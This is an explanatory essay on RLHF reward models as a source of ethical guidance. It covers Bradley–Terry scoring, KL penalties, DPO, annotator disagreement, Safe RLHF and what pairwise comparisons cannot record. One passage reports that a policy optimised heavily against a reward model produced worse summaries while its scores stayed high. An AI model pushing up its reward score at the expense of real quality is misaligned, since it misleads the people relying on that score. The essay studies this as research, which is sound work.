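# Reward models trained on human feedback as a source of ethical judgement, and the limits on scaling that feedback

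## Human feedback as a source of moral guidance for AI

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training AI models, people compare a model's outputs and choose the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and gives each output a numerical score. The first model then learns to produce outputs that score highly. Developers of chat assistants adopted the method in 2022, partly to make assistants more useful and partly to stop them from abusing people, misleading them or helping them commit crimes. Where the method serves that second purpose, the score works as a moral judgement, made repeatedly during training without human review.

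### Why a pretrained model needs more training

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. Developers first train it to predict the next piece across an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet. This stage is called pretraining, and all later training is called post-training. A pretrained model contains a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush's name, then produces text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model with post-training, answers in two sentences.

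The internet contains advice on forging a signature as well as advice on comforting a widow, and training a model to predict internet text does not favour one over the other. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, observed that predicting the next word on a webpage is a different goal from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely". Training a model to imitate good human examples only partly solves this problem. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, pointed out that the imitation objective does not distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the wrong choice between two synonyms.

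Nobody has a formula for scoring conduct that a model could maximise. A rule against stating falsehoods would forbid fiction, and every exception for fiction would need exceptions of its own. Yet most people who read two answers to a delicate request will have a reaction to them within a minute. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, expected human feedback to have its greatest advantage where people have complicated intuitions that they can easily express but that are "difficult to formalize and automate". Moral reactions fit that description well.

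### One comparison, followed through training

Suppose a user writes that her father has a few days to live and keeps asking whether his two sons have made peace. They have not, but she wants a message, written as if from one of the brothers, telling him they have.

By this point the model has usually had some training on example answers written by people, so it replies like an assistant. It generates two answers. One is the message she asked for, warm and convincing. The other declines to forge the brother's words and instead offers something true that she could read aloud, that both sons love him and are on their way. An annotator, a person paid or asked to compare AI outputs, reads the two and picks the honest one. The record of that choice, called a preference label, contains the prompt, the two answers and which one was picked, but typically not the reason.

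Developers collect tens of thousands of such labels, most of them on prompts with no moral content, and fit the reward model to them by adjusting the network until chosen answers tend to score above rejected ones. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that a person would choose one over the other. Nothing in the data marks a case as being about honesty, mercy or forgery, so the network learns whatever features best separate chosen answers from rejected ones.

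The next stage doesn't require the annotators. The assistant, now called the policy, generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as, is included in part because the reward model's scores become unreliable on text unlike anything the annotators saw. If a user later asks for help hiding a diagnosis from a grandmother, a request no annotator saw, the policy's answer depends on how training on the dying father's case and all the others generalizes.

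### Ethical feedback and its two uses

The label in this example is ethical feedback, a training signal meant to teach a model which conduct is morally better, worse or forbidden. Much of RLHF does not involve ethical feedback, since many labels are based on clarity or format. Ethical feedback also does not have to be a choice between two outputs or come from a person.

Human feedback is best known for shaping chat assistants, whose conduct consists of what they write. Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gathered two separate sets of labels. For helpfulness, annotators asked the model for assistance and chose the more helpful and honest answer. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, for instance by seeking help with a bank robbery, and marked the more harmful of two answers. The harmlessness set had about 44,000 comparisons and the helpfulness set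 about 118,000. A reward model trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance at judging the other. A helpfulness score therefore favours the wrong answer to many morally important requests, and an assistant trained on it alone would comply with a request to forge a message.

The other use is to score the actions of an agent, a system that takes steps in an environment rather than only answering. The moral signal is usually added to a reward for completing the task. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) used data about human behaviour to give agents an extra reward for ethical actions in small simulated worlds, such as one about driving and rescuing people. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) used people's numerical morality ratings of 50 short action descriptions directly as an agent's reward.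 In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), a language model trained on moral judgements is given each action of a text-based agent as a sentence beginning with "I" and scores how immoral it is. One of the baseline agents in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) is trained with a comparable penalty for harm.

A recent case shows the arithmetic. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) trains language models on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or betray, and compares two rewards:

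$$R = R_{\text{env}} + \alpha R_{\text{action}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad R = R_{\text{env}} + \beta R_{\text{reasoning}}$$

$R_{\text{env}}$ is the payoff in the game, $R_{\text{action}}$ is a moral judgement of the move, and $R_{\text{reasoning}}$ is an AI judge's score, from 0 to 4, for the moral reasoning behind the move. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were both 0.5. The researchers did not validate the judge against human moral judgements, which is a considerable gap if the aim is to train moral conduct. Because the terms are added together, a large enough payoff outweighs any fixed moral penalty, so the reward discourages wrongdoing but does not rule it out.

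*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a "moral judge", who may be a human, who tells the agent which obligation it breached and the reason for that obligation. The agent then revises its stock of reasons so that it treats later situations with the same morally relevant facts the same way. This feedback is much more informative than a preference label, but the method is very different from how developers train chat assistants.

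### Where the method came from

RLHF began as a way to save human time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train agents on tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour but cannot easily demonstrate or specify it. The agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so having a person reward them directly would have taken too much time. Instead, a reward model was trained on human comparisons. People compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, typically took three to five seconds per comparison, and judged less than 1% of what the agent did. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips. None of the tasks involved moral judgement, though the paper closes with the hope that powerful systems might one day serve "complex human values".

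Stiennon and colleagues applied the approach to language by training models to summarise Reddit posts. Annotators preferred the summaries from their smaller model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size trained only by imitation. The researchers wrote that what makes a good summary is fairly clear, but cautioned that where people disagree about correct behaviour, researchers' own labels are probably the wrong standard, and members of affected groups should help define the standard.

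Two projects in the spring of 2022 extended RLHF to a wide range of tasks. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained InstructGPT to follow instructions of almost any kind. Annotators preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. Anthropic's assistant followed within weeks and was also trained to be harmless. ChatGPT then made RLHF widely known.

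By 2026, Lambert describes RLHF as just one part of post-training, alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) adds rubrics, which are written criteria that an AI judge marks one by one and then combines into a score. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), preference-based reward models apply broadly but can be opaque, whereas verifiable rewards are reliable but need outcomes that a machine can check.

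No program can check the answer to a moral question, such as whether the daughter should have had her forged message, the way it can check whether code runs. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) names the lack of rule-based verifiers for ethical justifications as an obstacle to training on them. The remaining options are human labels and AI judges working from written principles, and large developers use both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes post-training aimed at the values in a written constitution, and reports that paid workers still help to improve the company's models through "preference selection".

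### The case for relying on it, as five premises

To treat a reward model's score as ethical guidance is to accept a chain of claims, whether or not anyone spells them out:

1. The labels express moral judgement.
2. Combining many people's labels keeps what matters in them.
3. The reward model learns that moral content, and not something that merely tends to accompany it.
4. The score stays a good guide once a policy trains to push it up.
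5. Developers can get enough labels from competent people.

The argument needs all five, and there is early evidence bearing on each.

The judgement a label expresses depends a good deal on the annotator's instructions. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. An annotator whose morals hadn't changed could therefore prefer a helpful but dishonest response in training and an honest one in evaluation. Bai and colleagues mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, hoping that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for looser control. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, object that this leaves ethical standards to crowdworkers with no framework to guide them, and invites inconsistency.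 The objection has force, although a detailed framework would make the labels reflect the developer's ethics more than the annotators'.

The judgements being combined often conflict. Annotators for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. At Anthropic, researchers and annotators agreed about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. These figures cover every sort of prompt, so we can't tell from them how much of the disagreement was moral. Annotators would surely have some moral disagreement about the dying father, since plenty of decent people would give him his peace.

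There is better evidence that reward models learn something general. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four groups of annotators and tested them on a fifth, accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%. This suggests that reward models can predict the choices of new annotators, at least those hired and instructed in similar ways. It does not show whether the predictions rest on the features that made an answer right.

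A reward model is more likely to fail when a policy is trained to maximise its score than when it is only tested. Stiennon and colleagues optimised summarisation policies against a reward model to different degrees and asked annotators to judge the summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavy optimisation made them worse while their predicted quality stayed high. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

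Jan Leike and colleagues wrote in 2018 that reward modelling is "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", provided that developers can supply enough feedback (quoted in Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023, *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*). But more feedback does not correct labels that annotators chose by following an instruction sheet, or recover minority views lost in averaging. Lambert and colleagues trace this optimism about feedback to older assumptions that RLHF inherited: that human preferences exist, that all of them can be measured, and that a higher reward means better behaviour. The last assumption came from fields such as control engineering, where success has a clear definition.

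### Three senses in which human feedback may not scale

Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues write that RLHF is very difficult to scale up because it needs high-quality human labels. This common complaint can mean at least three things.

Human feedback can be hard to scale because it is expensive and slow to collect. A person can compare two robot clips in seconds, but the training set for Stiennon and colleagues, which covered only short summaries, took thousands of annotator hours and a lot of researcher time. Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor label most comparisons to save money, so they could not see where contractors disagreed on them. A larger budget directly eases this problem.

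Scaling human feedback can mean covering more situations and more people. The InstructGPT annotators were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and over 96% of the data was in English. People cannot supervise a model on every task it performs, so developers rely on what it learns from labelled cases carrying over to unlabelled ones. InstructGPT often followed instructions in other languages despite very little training on them. But it also tended to go along with questions built on a false premise, which the researchers attributed to how few such questions the training set contained. More funding helps fill such gaps only if someone knows which situations and people are missing.

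It can also mean competence, the ability of annotators to judge what is in front of them. Bai and colleagues did not expect their annotators to do much fact-checking, and found that they often preferred answers containing web links that did not work, which they could have discovered by clicking. Stiennon and colleagues considered future tasks whose outputs people cannot easily evaluate, and suggested training AI systems to help them. The forged message is an easy case because everything an annotator needs is on the page. If the daughter had instead asked whether to move her father onto an experimental drug, and one of the two answers had subtly overstated its benefits, an annotator with no medical training could well have preferred that answer. Adding a thousand more annotators without that training would only reinforce the reward model's error.

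## How a reward model is learned from human comparisons

A developer uses tens of thousands of preference labels, like the one from the daughter's request, to train a function that scores any output, including outputs no annotator has seen. The arithmetic is simple, and it creates some of the score's moral limits, which would remain even if every annotator were wise and careful.

### From choices to a single number

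Training a reward model starts with outputs to compare. Ouyang and colleagues generated most of theirs with a model they had already trained on example answers, and asked annotators to rank between four and nine outputs for each prompt. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs, but many of these pairs share an output, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, learning the quirks of its training examples and predicting new choices less accurately. Training on all the pairs from a prompt together solved this.

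Other developers ask for one choice at a time, and the form of the question varies. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, describes how annotators for Anthropic's early assistant used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they had to favour one response. The public comparison site Chatbot Arena lets people declare a tie. Almost everyone then reduces each judgement to a "chosen" and a "rejected" response before training.

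The reward model usually begins as a copy of a language model, whose last layer produces the probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers replace that layer with one that outputs a single number. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they usually read this number at the final token, when the network has processed the whole prompt and output. The network therefore starts with whatever pretraining taught it about letters, brothers and deathbeds, and only has to learn how these affect people's choices. It need not be as large as the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used reward models with 6 billion parameters even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, because the largest reward models were unstable in training and needed far more computing power.

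### The Bradley–Terry formula and its loss

The formula that connects scores to choices takes its name from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If outputs A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that an annotator chooses A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1.0 gives 73%, and a gap of 2.0 gives 88%.

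The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the choice the annotator actually made:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the honest answer to the daughter, A, currently scores 1.0 more than the forged message, B, which gives A a predicted probability of 0.73 of being chosen. If the annotator chooses A, the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, or 0.31, and training pushes the two scores apart with a force of 0.27. If the annotator chooses B, the loss is $-\ln 0.27$, or 1.31, and training pushes the scores together with a force of 0.73. The more surprising label therefore changes the network more. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression, a standard way of predicting yes-or-no outcomes, applied to differences between scores.

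Suppose 100 annotators judge this pair and 73 choose the honest answer. The 73 small pushes and the 27 large ones balance when the predicted probability is 73%, which means a gap of $\ln(73/27)$, about 0.99. The fitted gap is the same whether the other 27 clicked carelessly or thought hard and concluded that a dying man's peace matters more than the literal truth, because only the counts enter the calculation.

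Real datasets rarely have close to 100 labels per pair. Many pairs have only one, and when there are several, developers often keep only the majority's choice, so a 73 to 27 split is recorded as a win for A. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained some Bradley–Terry reward models on majority choices and others on every individual label. Both kinds of model favoured one output about as strongly on divided pairs as on pairs where the annotators agreed. A trained network's prediction can therefore be far from 73%, even though that prediction would minimise the loss over all 100 labels.

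### Training the policy on the score

Once the reward model is fitted, the policy trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an output, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started as. The first term is the average score of the policy's outputs. The second is the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it discourages moving away from the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy near text that the reward model can score accurately and prevents it from producing only a few high-scoring outputs. However, the penalty discourages the policy from dropping the starting model's bad habits as well as its good ones.

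This objective has an exact solution, a policy that multiplies the starting model's probability for each output by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. The odds of A over B are therefore the starting odds times $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 1 and the starting model was equally likely to write either answer, a reward gap of 1.0 makes the policy write the honest answer 73% of the time, the same rate at which annotators preferred it.

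Developers set $\beta$ much lower. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, used 0.05 in their main training runs. At that value the same gap multiplies the odds by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Training stops far short of this optimum but moves towards it, so a clear but limited majority among annotators can become close to a fixed rule in the policy. The annotators did not ask for this rule, which results from a setting that engineers choose mainly to keep training stable and the score reliable.

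### Training without a separate reward model, and with one that writes

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same labels but skips the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the exact solution can be run backwards: if the scores determine the best policy, then the policy also reveals the scores. An output's score equals $\beta \ln(\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels when one output's score is subtracted from another's. Substituting into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

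$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}})} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}})}\right)$$

which trains the policy on the labels directly, with no reinforcement learning. The policy then contains an implicit reward model, but usually a worse one. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared the two kinds using the same data, loss and starting network, and found that implicit reward models often generalise worse, especially when the wording differs from the training data. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) had already reported a consistent gap. For ethical feedback, DPO inherits every limit of the labels and the formula, and it also removes the separate score that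 a developer could have tested before the policy learned from it.

A generative reward model, by contrast, keeps the language model's ability to write and produces a critique of the outputs, sometimes with a long chain of reasoning, before giving a verdict. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes two ways to get a numerical score: take the probability the model gives to the word "yes" after its reasoning, or attach a scoring layer that runs after the critique. The DeepSeek-GRM models in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) write the principles they will apply to the case, then the critiques. They do this several times, and a vote across the results sets the final score. A developer can also use a general model with suitable instructions. The prompt in *Thinking Without Words* (2026) tells a model to score an answer from 0 to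 10 and explain the score in a few sentences. "Considers ethical implications" is one of fifteen points on the prompt's list, alongside proper formatting and avoiding tangents.

### How often annotators and reward models agree

Annotators hired for InstructGPT without a screening test agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. Those who labelled its training data agreed 72.6% of the time, and the reward models matched their choices almost as often, at 72.4%. A more recent result is not much higher: the best model in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) matches 76.7% of the human choices in HelpSteer3, a dataset labelled by expert annotators. The prompts and annotators differ, so the gap between 72.4% and 76.7% doesn't measure progress, but in both cases the models fail to predict about a quarter of the choices.

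Much of that quarter may be impossible to predict. A reward model is given the prompt and the outputs but not the annotator's identity, so it makes the same prediction for every annotator. On the pair that splits annotators 73 to 27, its best prediction is A, and no amount of training can raise its accuracy above 73%.

For a whole dataset, this ceiling depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. If every pair splits annotators in the same proportion, with a share $p$ choosing the more popular output, two annotators agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. An agreement rate of 72.6% then gives a $p$ of about 0.84, so a perfect reward model would score 84%. If annotators are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the ceiling is 72.6%, the agreement rate itself. From the agreement rate alone, we can conclude only that the InstructGPT reward models, at 72.4%,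 were somewhere between almost perfect and 11 points short of the ceiling.

Some researchers correct for this. *TripScore* (2025), a study of AI travel planning in which judgements fell into three classes, derives a ceiling of about 84% from an agreement rate of 71.7% between annotators. It then adjusts its model's measured agreement from 60.3% to 68.9%. This correction assumes that each case has a hidden right answer that annotators miss at random, which on a moral question would mean that every dissenter was mistaken. Zhang and colleagues give good reason to doubt this assumption. Annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in another, and most of the disagreements in a sample came from taste or unclear prompts. Answer length played a part in 38% and 44% of the sampled disagreements, and output errors in only 14% and 24%.

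Agreement rates can also rise because researchers remove dissenting ratings and annotators. *HelpSteer2* (2024) collected up to five ratings per answer, kept the three that agreed most, and removed annotators who consistently disagreed with the others. Agreement on helpfulness reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.706, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues restored the discarded ratings and got 0.389, but they measured agreement on which answer annotators preferred and how strongly, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

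Benchmarks can avoid the ceiling by testing against checked answers. In RewardBench 2, a reward model must pick the one correct output out of four, so guessing gets 25%. For example, a program checks whether an output obeyed a precise instruction, and the researchers verified every mathematics item by hand. The best of the more than 100 reward models they tested averaged 84.1%, with 96.7% on safety and 66.3% on following precise instructions. The safety score mostly measures performance on cases where the right response is fairly settled, unlike the dying father's case, because Malik and colleagues deliberately kept that part of the benchmark conservative where users might disagree about what a model should do.

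High benchmark accuracy doesn't guarantee a good policy either, and Lambert calls this kind of accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". When Malik and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of 16 outputs, benchmark scores predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87. When they trained policies by reinforcement learning, every reasonably good reward model gave about the same result, but some of the highest scorers did badly because they were built on a different model from the policy.

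### What a comparison leaves out

Suppose the model had generated two forged messages for the daughter, one graceful and one clumsy, and the annotator, who had to choose one, picked the graceful one. That label would have the same form as the label preferring the honest answer to the forgery, and training on it would raise the score of a good forgery in the same way. A comparison can record that one output is better than another, but not whether either is permissible.

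Rafailov and colleagues show that adding any fixed amount to the scores of all outputs for a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. A score of 3 on one prompt and −2 on another therefore doesn't mean that the first answer is acceptable and the second isn't. Scores often have a zero point, but it is only a convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that example answers written by annotators averaged zero, which doesn't make zero a boundary between right and wrong.

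A policy only has to choose among outputs, so knowing which is best may be enough. If an honest alternative or a refusal is among the outputs compared, it can win, and the policy will learn to produce it. This probably explains much of why RLHF works as well as it does. But the model must first generate an acceptable output. Picking only the best also loses the distinction between second best and forbidden. A dull but honest letter and a vicious one may both lose to a warm honest letter, and both go into the data as "rejected".

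The size of a Bradley–Terry gap measures how lopsided the annotators' choices are, not how wrong an answer is. If 99 of 100 annotators prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, the fitted gap is $\ln(99/1)$, about 4.6. The gap between honesty and forgery in the earlier example was 0.99. On this scale the spelling mistake is more than four times as bad as the forgery, because annotators agree more about the spelling mistake. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) goes further and holds that pairwise data identify only the order of the answers, with no zero point, scale or distances.

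The comparison also doesn't record the annotator's reasons. Someone who rejected the forged message may have objected to deceiving the father or to putting words in the brother's mouth, or may just have disliked the prose. These reasons generalise differently. Hiding a diagnosis from a grandmother deceives her without forging anyone's words, so the first objection applies but the second doesn't. The reward model can learn which reason applied only from other labels, if they happen to distinguish the reasons.

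Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, show that some moral views can't be expressed in single comparisons. They model a person as holding several priorities about how a decision rule should behave, each with its own authority. Some of these priorities concern the rule as a whole. An annotator may want an assistant to treat jokes about different religions alike, but whether a given joke is acceptable then depends on the assistant's responses to other prompts, which the annotator can't see. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons can't capture the strongest priorities of this kind at all. Priorities that apply case by case can also conflict so deeply that the person has no decisive answer, as when a runaway trolley will kill either their mother or a thousand strangers. If forced to choose, the person may answer arbitrarily. Bradley–Terry corresponds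 to the special case in which neither problem arises and all indecision is noise.

Most of their examples, such as trolley cases and kidney allocation, are simpler than chat, and they leave aside the difficulty of controlling a large language model. But their results concern the information in a comparison, so the results apply wherever developers collect comparisons as evidence of people's values. They also suggest an easy improvement, which is to let people report that they are undecided. In their simulations, this considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn people's preferences.

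### Ratings, harm scores and written reasons

The most direct remedy is to ask annotators for more than a choice. They can rate each answer separately, as they did for HelpSteer2 on a scale from 1 to 5, so two bad answers can both get a 1. A reward model can learn to predict these ratings, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) combines ratings and comparisons to build what was then the highest-scoring model on the original RewardBench. In a milder change, annotators still compare answers but also record whether one is slightly or much better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that reward models trained on these graded choices make less confident predictions when the preference is subtle.

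People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to apply a rating scale consistently, and a 2 out of 5 for helpfulness still doesn't mean "forbidden". Asking about harm directly is also difficult. Ouyang and colleagues at first had annotators mark whether outputs were "potentially harmful", but stopped because this took too much guesswork about how people would use the outputs. They switched to narrower questions, such as whether an output denigrates a protected group, but trained their reward model only on the annotators' rankings.

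Comparisons alone don't establish a line between permissible and forbidden outputs. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) offers the best way to add one. Annotators first label each output in a pair safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, so both outputs can be unsafe. They then rank the two for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model, while the harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a cost model, which scores harm. The researchers set the cost model's zero at an imaginary output exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. They treat each "unsafe" label as a comparison in which the real output was more harmful than the imaginary one, which lets them include the safety labels in a Bradley–Terry model.

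The policy then maximises the reward $r$ subject to a limit on the cost $c$:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \leq \tau$$

During training, the weight on harm rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls once the policy is within it. This differs from a fixed moral penalty, which a large enough task reward can always outweigh. After three rounds, human evaluators found the model more helpful and less harmful than the starting model.

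However, the limit applies to the average, so a few harmful outputs can be offset by many very safe ones. Dai and colleagues would have preferred every output to meet the limit, but found that hard to achieve with reinforcement learning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists later methods that tighten this, including one that requires a safety guarantee with high statistical confidence. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also objects that a cost model trained on comparisons must rank one of two outputs as more harmful even when both are harmless. The safe and unsafe labels should counteract this, but the paper gives two harmless outputs that the cost model marked as unsafe. Its alternative drops comparisons and trains only on safe and unsafe labels, treating anything with a possible malicious use as unsafe. This draws a clear but very strict line, and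 any such line depends on whoever writes the categories, since a merciful forgery is forbidden only if one of them covers it.

Generative reward models write down reasons for their judgements, but these are not necessarily the lost reasons behind people's choices. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split annotators' written explanations from HelpSteer3 into separate points and measured how many of them 19 language models could recover when judging the same pairs. The best model recovered about 40%. In one case, an expert preferred one set of advertisements partly because the other broke a 100-character limit. OpenAI's o3 and its smaller o3-mini both picked the expert's choice, but o3 gave three of the expert's four reasons, while o3-mini gave none of them and praised the emojis and labels instead.

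Training a reward model only to reach the right verdict can make its stated reasons worse. When Chen and colleagues trained one only on whether its final choice matched the human one, its accuracy on the verdict rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but its accuracy on the individual criteria it had listed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. It was more often reaching the right verdict for unsound reasons. The figures rose to 76.7% and 65.8% when the researchers also guided the model towards good lists of criteria and had a second model, which could not see the verdict, check its judgement on each criterion. Stated reasons can therefore improve, but only if they are supervised along with the choice.

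These tests covered general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks, and we don't know how well the results carry over to moral reasons. The method in *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) could be adapted to find out. It turns annotators' written comments into principles that can be answered yes or no, such as whether the information is accurate. "Deceives a third party" would fit that format. It would distinguish the forged message from a merely clumsy one, but only if an annotator had mentioned the deception in a comment.

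## What an annotator's choice says about right and wrong

A man tells an assistant that his wife died of a heart attack. She had chest pains the day before, and he told her to rest. He asks whether she would be alive if he had called an ambulance. One answer says bluntly that she probably would be. The other says gently that nothing he did could have changed what happened. In this example, the blunt answer is accurate and the gentle one is false. An annotator picks the gentle one, and a developer trains a reward model on that choice.

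Using a reward model as an ethical guide means assuming that annotators' choices express moral judgement. An annotator's choice might do so, but it could also reflect a personal preference, obedience to the company's guidelines or a guess at what other people think, and the entry in the dataset would be the same in each case.

### Liking, judging, obeying and guessing

The annotator may simply have liked the gentle answer more, since the blunt one is painful to read, even for a stranger. Liking an answer isn't the same as thinking the assistant should give it, and if someone asked her, she might well say that lying to widowers is wrong.

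She may instead have made a moral judgement that mercy matters more than accuracy, because the man can't change anything now and the truth would only torment him. Another annotator could make the opposite judgement on equally moral grounds, because the man asked a direct question and deserves a true answer.

An annotator may choose an answer because the guidelines favour it. If the guidelines put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness, as InstructGPT's did for training data, an annotator following them could choose a gentle lie that she thinks is wrong.

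An annotator may pick the answer she expects others to choose. If the developer removes annotators who often disagree with the rest, as HelpSteer2's did, she has a reason to pick the popular answer, whatever she thinks of it.

These explanations imply different choices when circumstances change. New guidelines would change an obedient annotator's choice, and an opinion poll would change a guesser's. An annotator who chose the answer they liked more might switch if the blunt one were better written. A moral judgement should not change for any of these reasons, but it should change when the morally relevant facts do. Suppose the man adds that his daughter now has chest pains too. Telling him that an ambulance would have made no difference could then stop him from calling one for her, and she could die. An annotator who had chosen mercy over accuracy would have good reason to switch. A reward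 model trained on labels that record only which answer annotators liked could still favour the soothing one.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose something, a subjective liking for it, or a judgement that it is better all things considered. They imagine a developer asking users whether they would personally enjoy a model that generates copyrighted short stories, and most users saying yes. Adding up the answers might be a fair way to measure enjoyment, but it leaves out the legal and moral claims of the people who wrote the originals, because the developer didn't ask about them.

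### Three jobs an annotator might have

What a label should record depends on the annotator's role. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three possible roles and complains that developers rarely say which one they intend.

On the extension model, annotators stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case. They must obey the designers by answering as the designers would, and the designers can overrule any label they disagree with.

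On the evidence model, annotators know something the designers don't, so a designer who disagrees with them has a reason to reconsider. Annotators may know a fact, such as whether early treatment would have saved the man's wife, or what a community believes, such as whether people would find the blunt answer cruel. A good guess at other people's opinions is useful evidence about what a community believes, but poor evidence about medicine.

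On the authority model, annotators' decisions count because of who the annotators are, whether or not they are likely to be right. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". A lone contractor has no such authority, but a group might if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the company has agreed to let it decide.

Each role calls for a different way of running the work:

| Model | Choosing annotators | Instructing them | Checking their work | Combining their labels |
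|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Ask which answer best fits company policy | Compare labels with the designers' own answers, or with each other | A single verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Ask what is true, given what they know | Measure agreement between annotators | A single verdict is usually enough |
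| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Ask what most people would think | Don't rely on agreement or on the designers' answers | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Ask what the system should be allowed to do | Don't rely on agreement or on the designers' answers | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

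The checking column matters most in practice, because developers often report agreement rates as a sign of quality. If annotators are there to detect a fact, and they judge independently, agreement suggests that they have found it. If they are there to extend the designers' views, agreement is mainly a sign that they have understood those views. But if the aim is to learn what the public thinks about the widower, and the public splits 60 to 40, two people picked at random will agree only 52% of the time. Agreement of 90% among annotators would then be a warning that the developer had hired an unrepresentative group or coached them.

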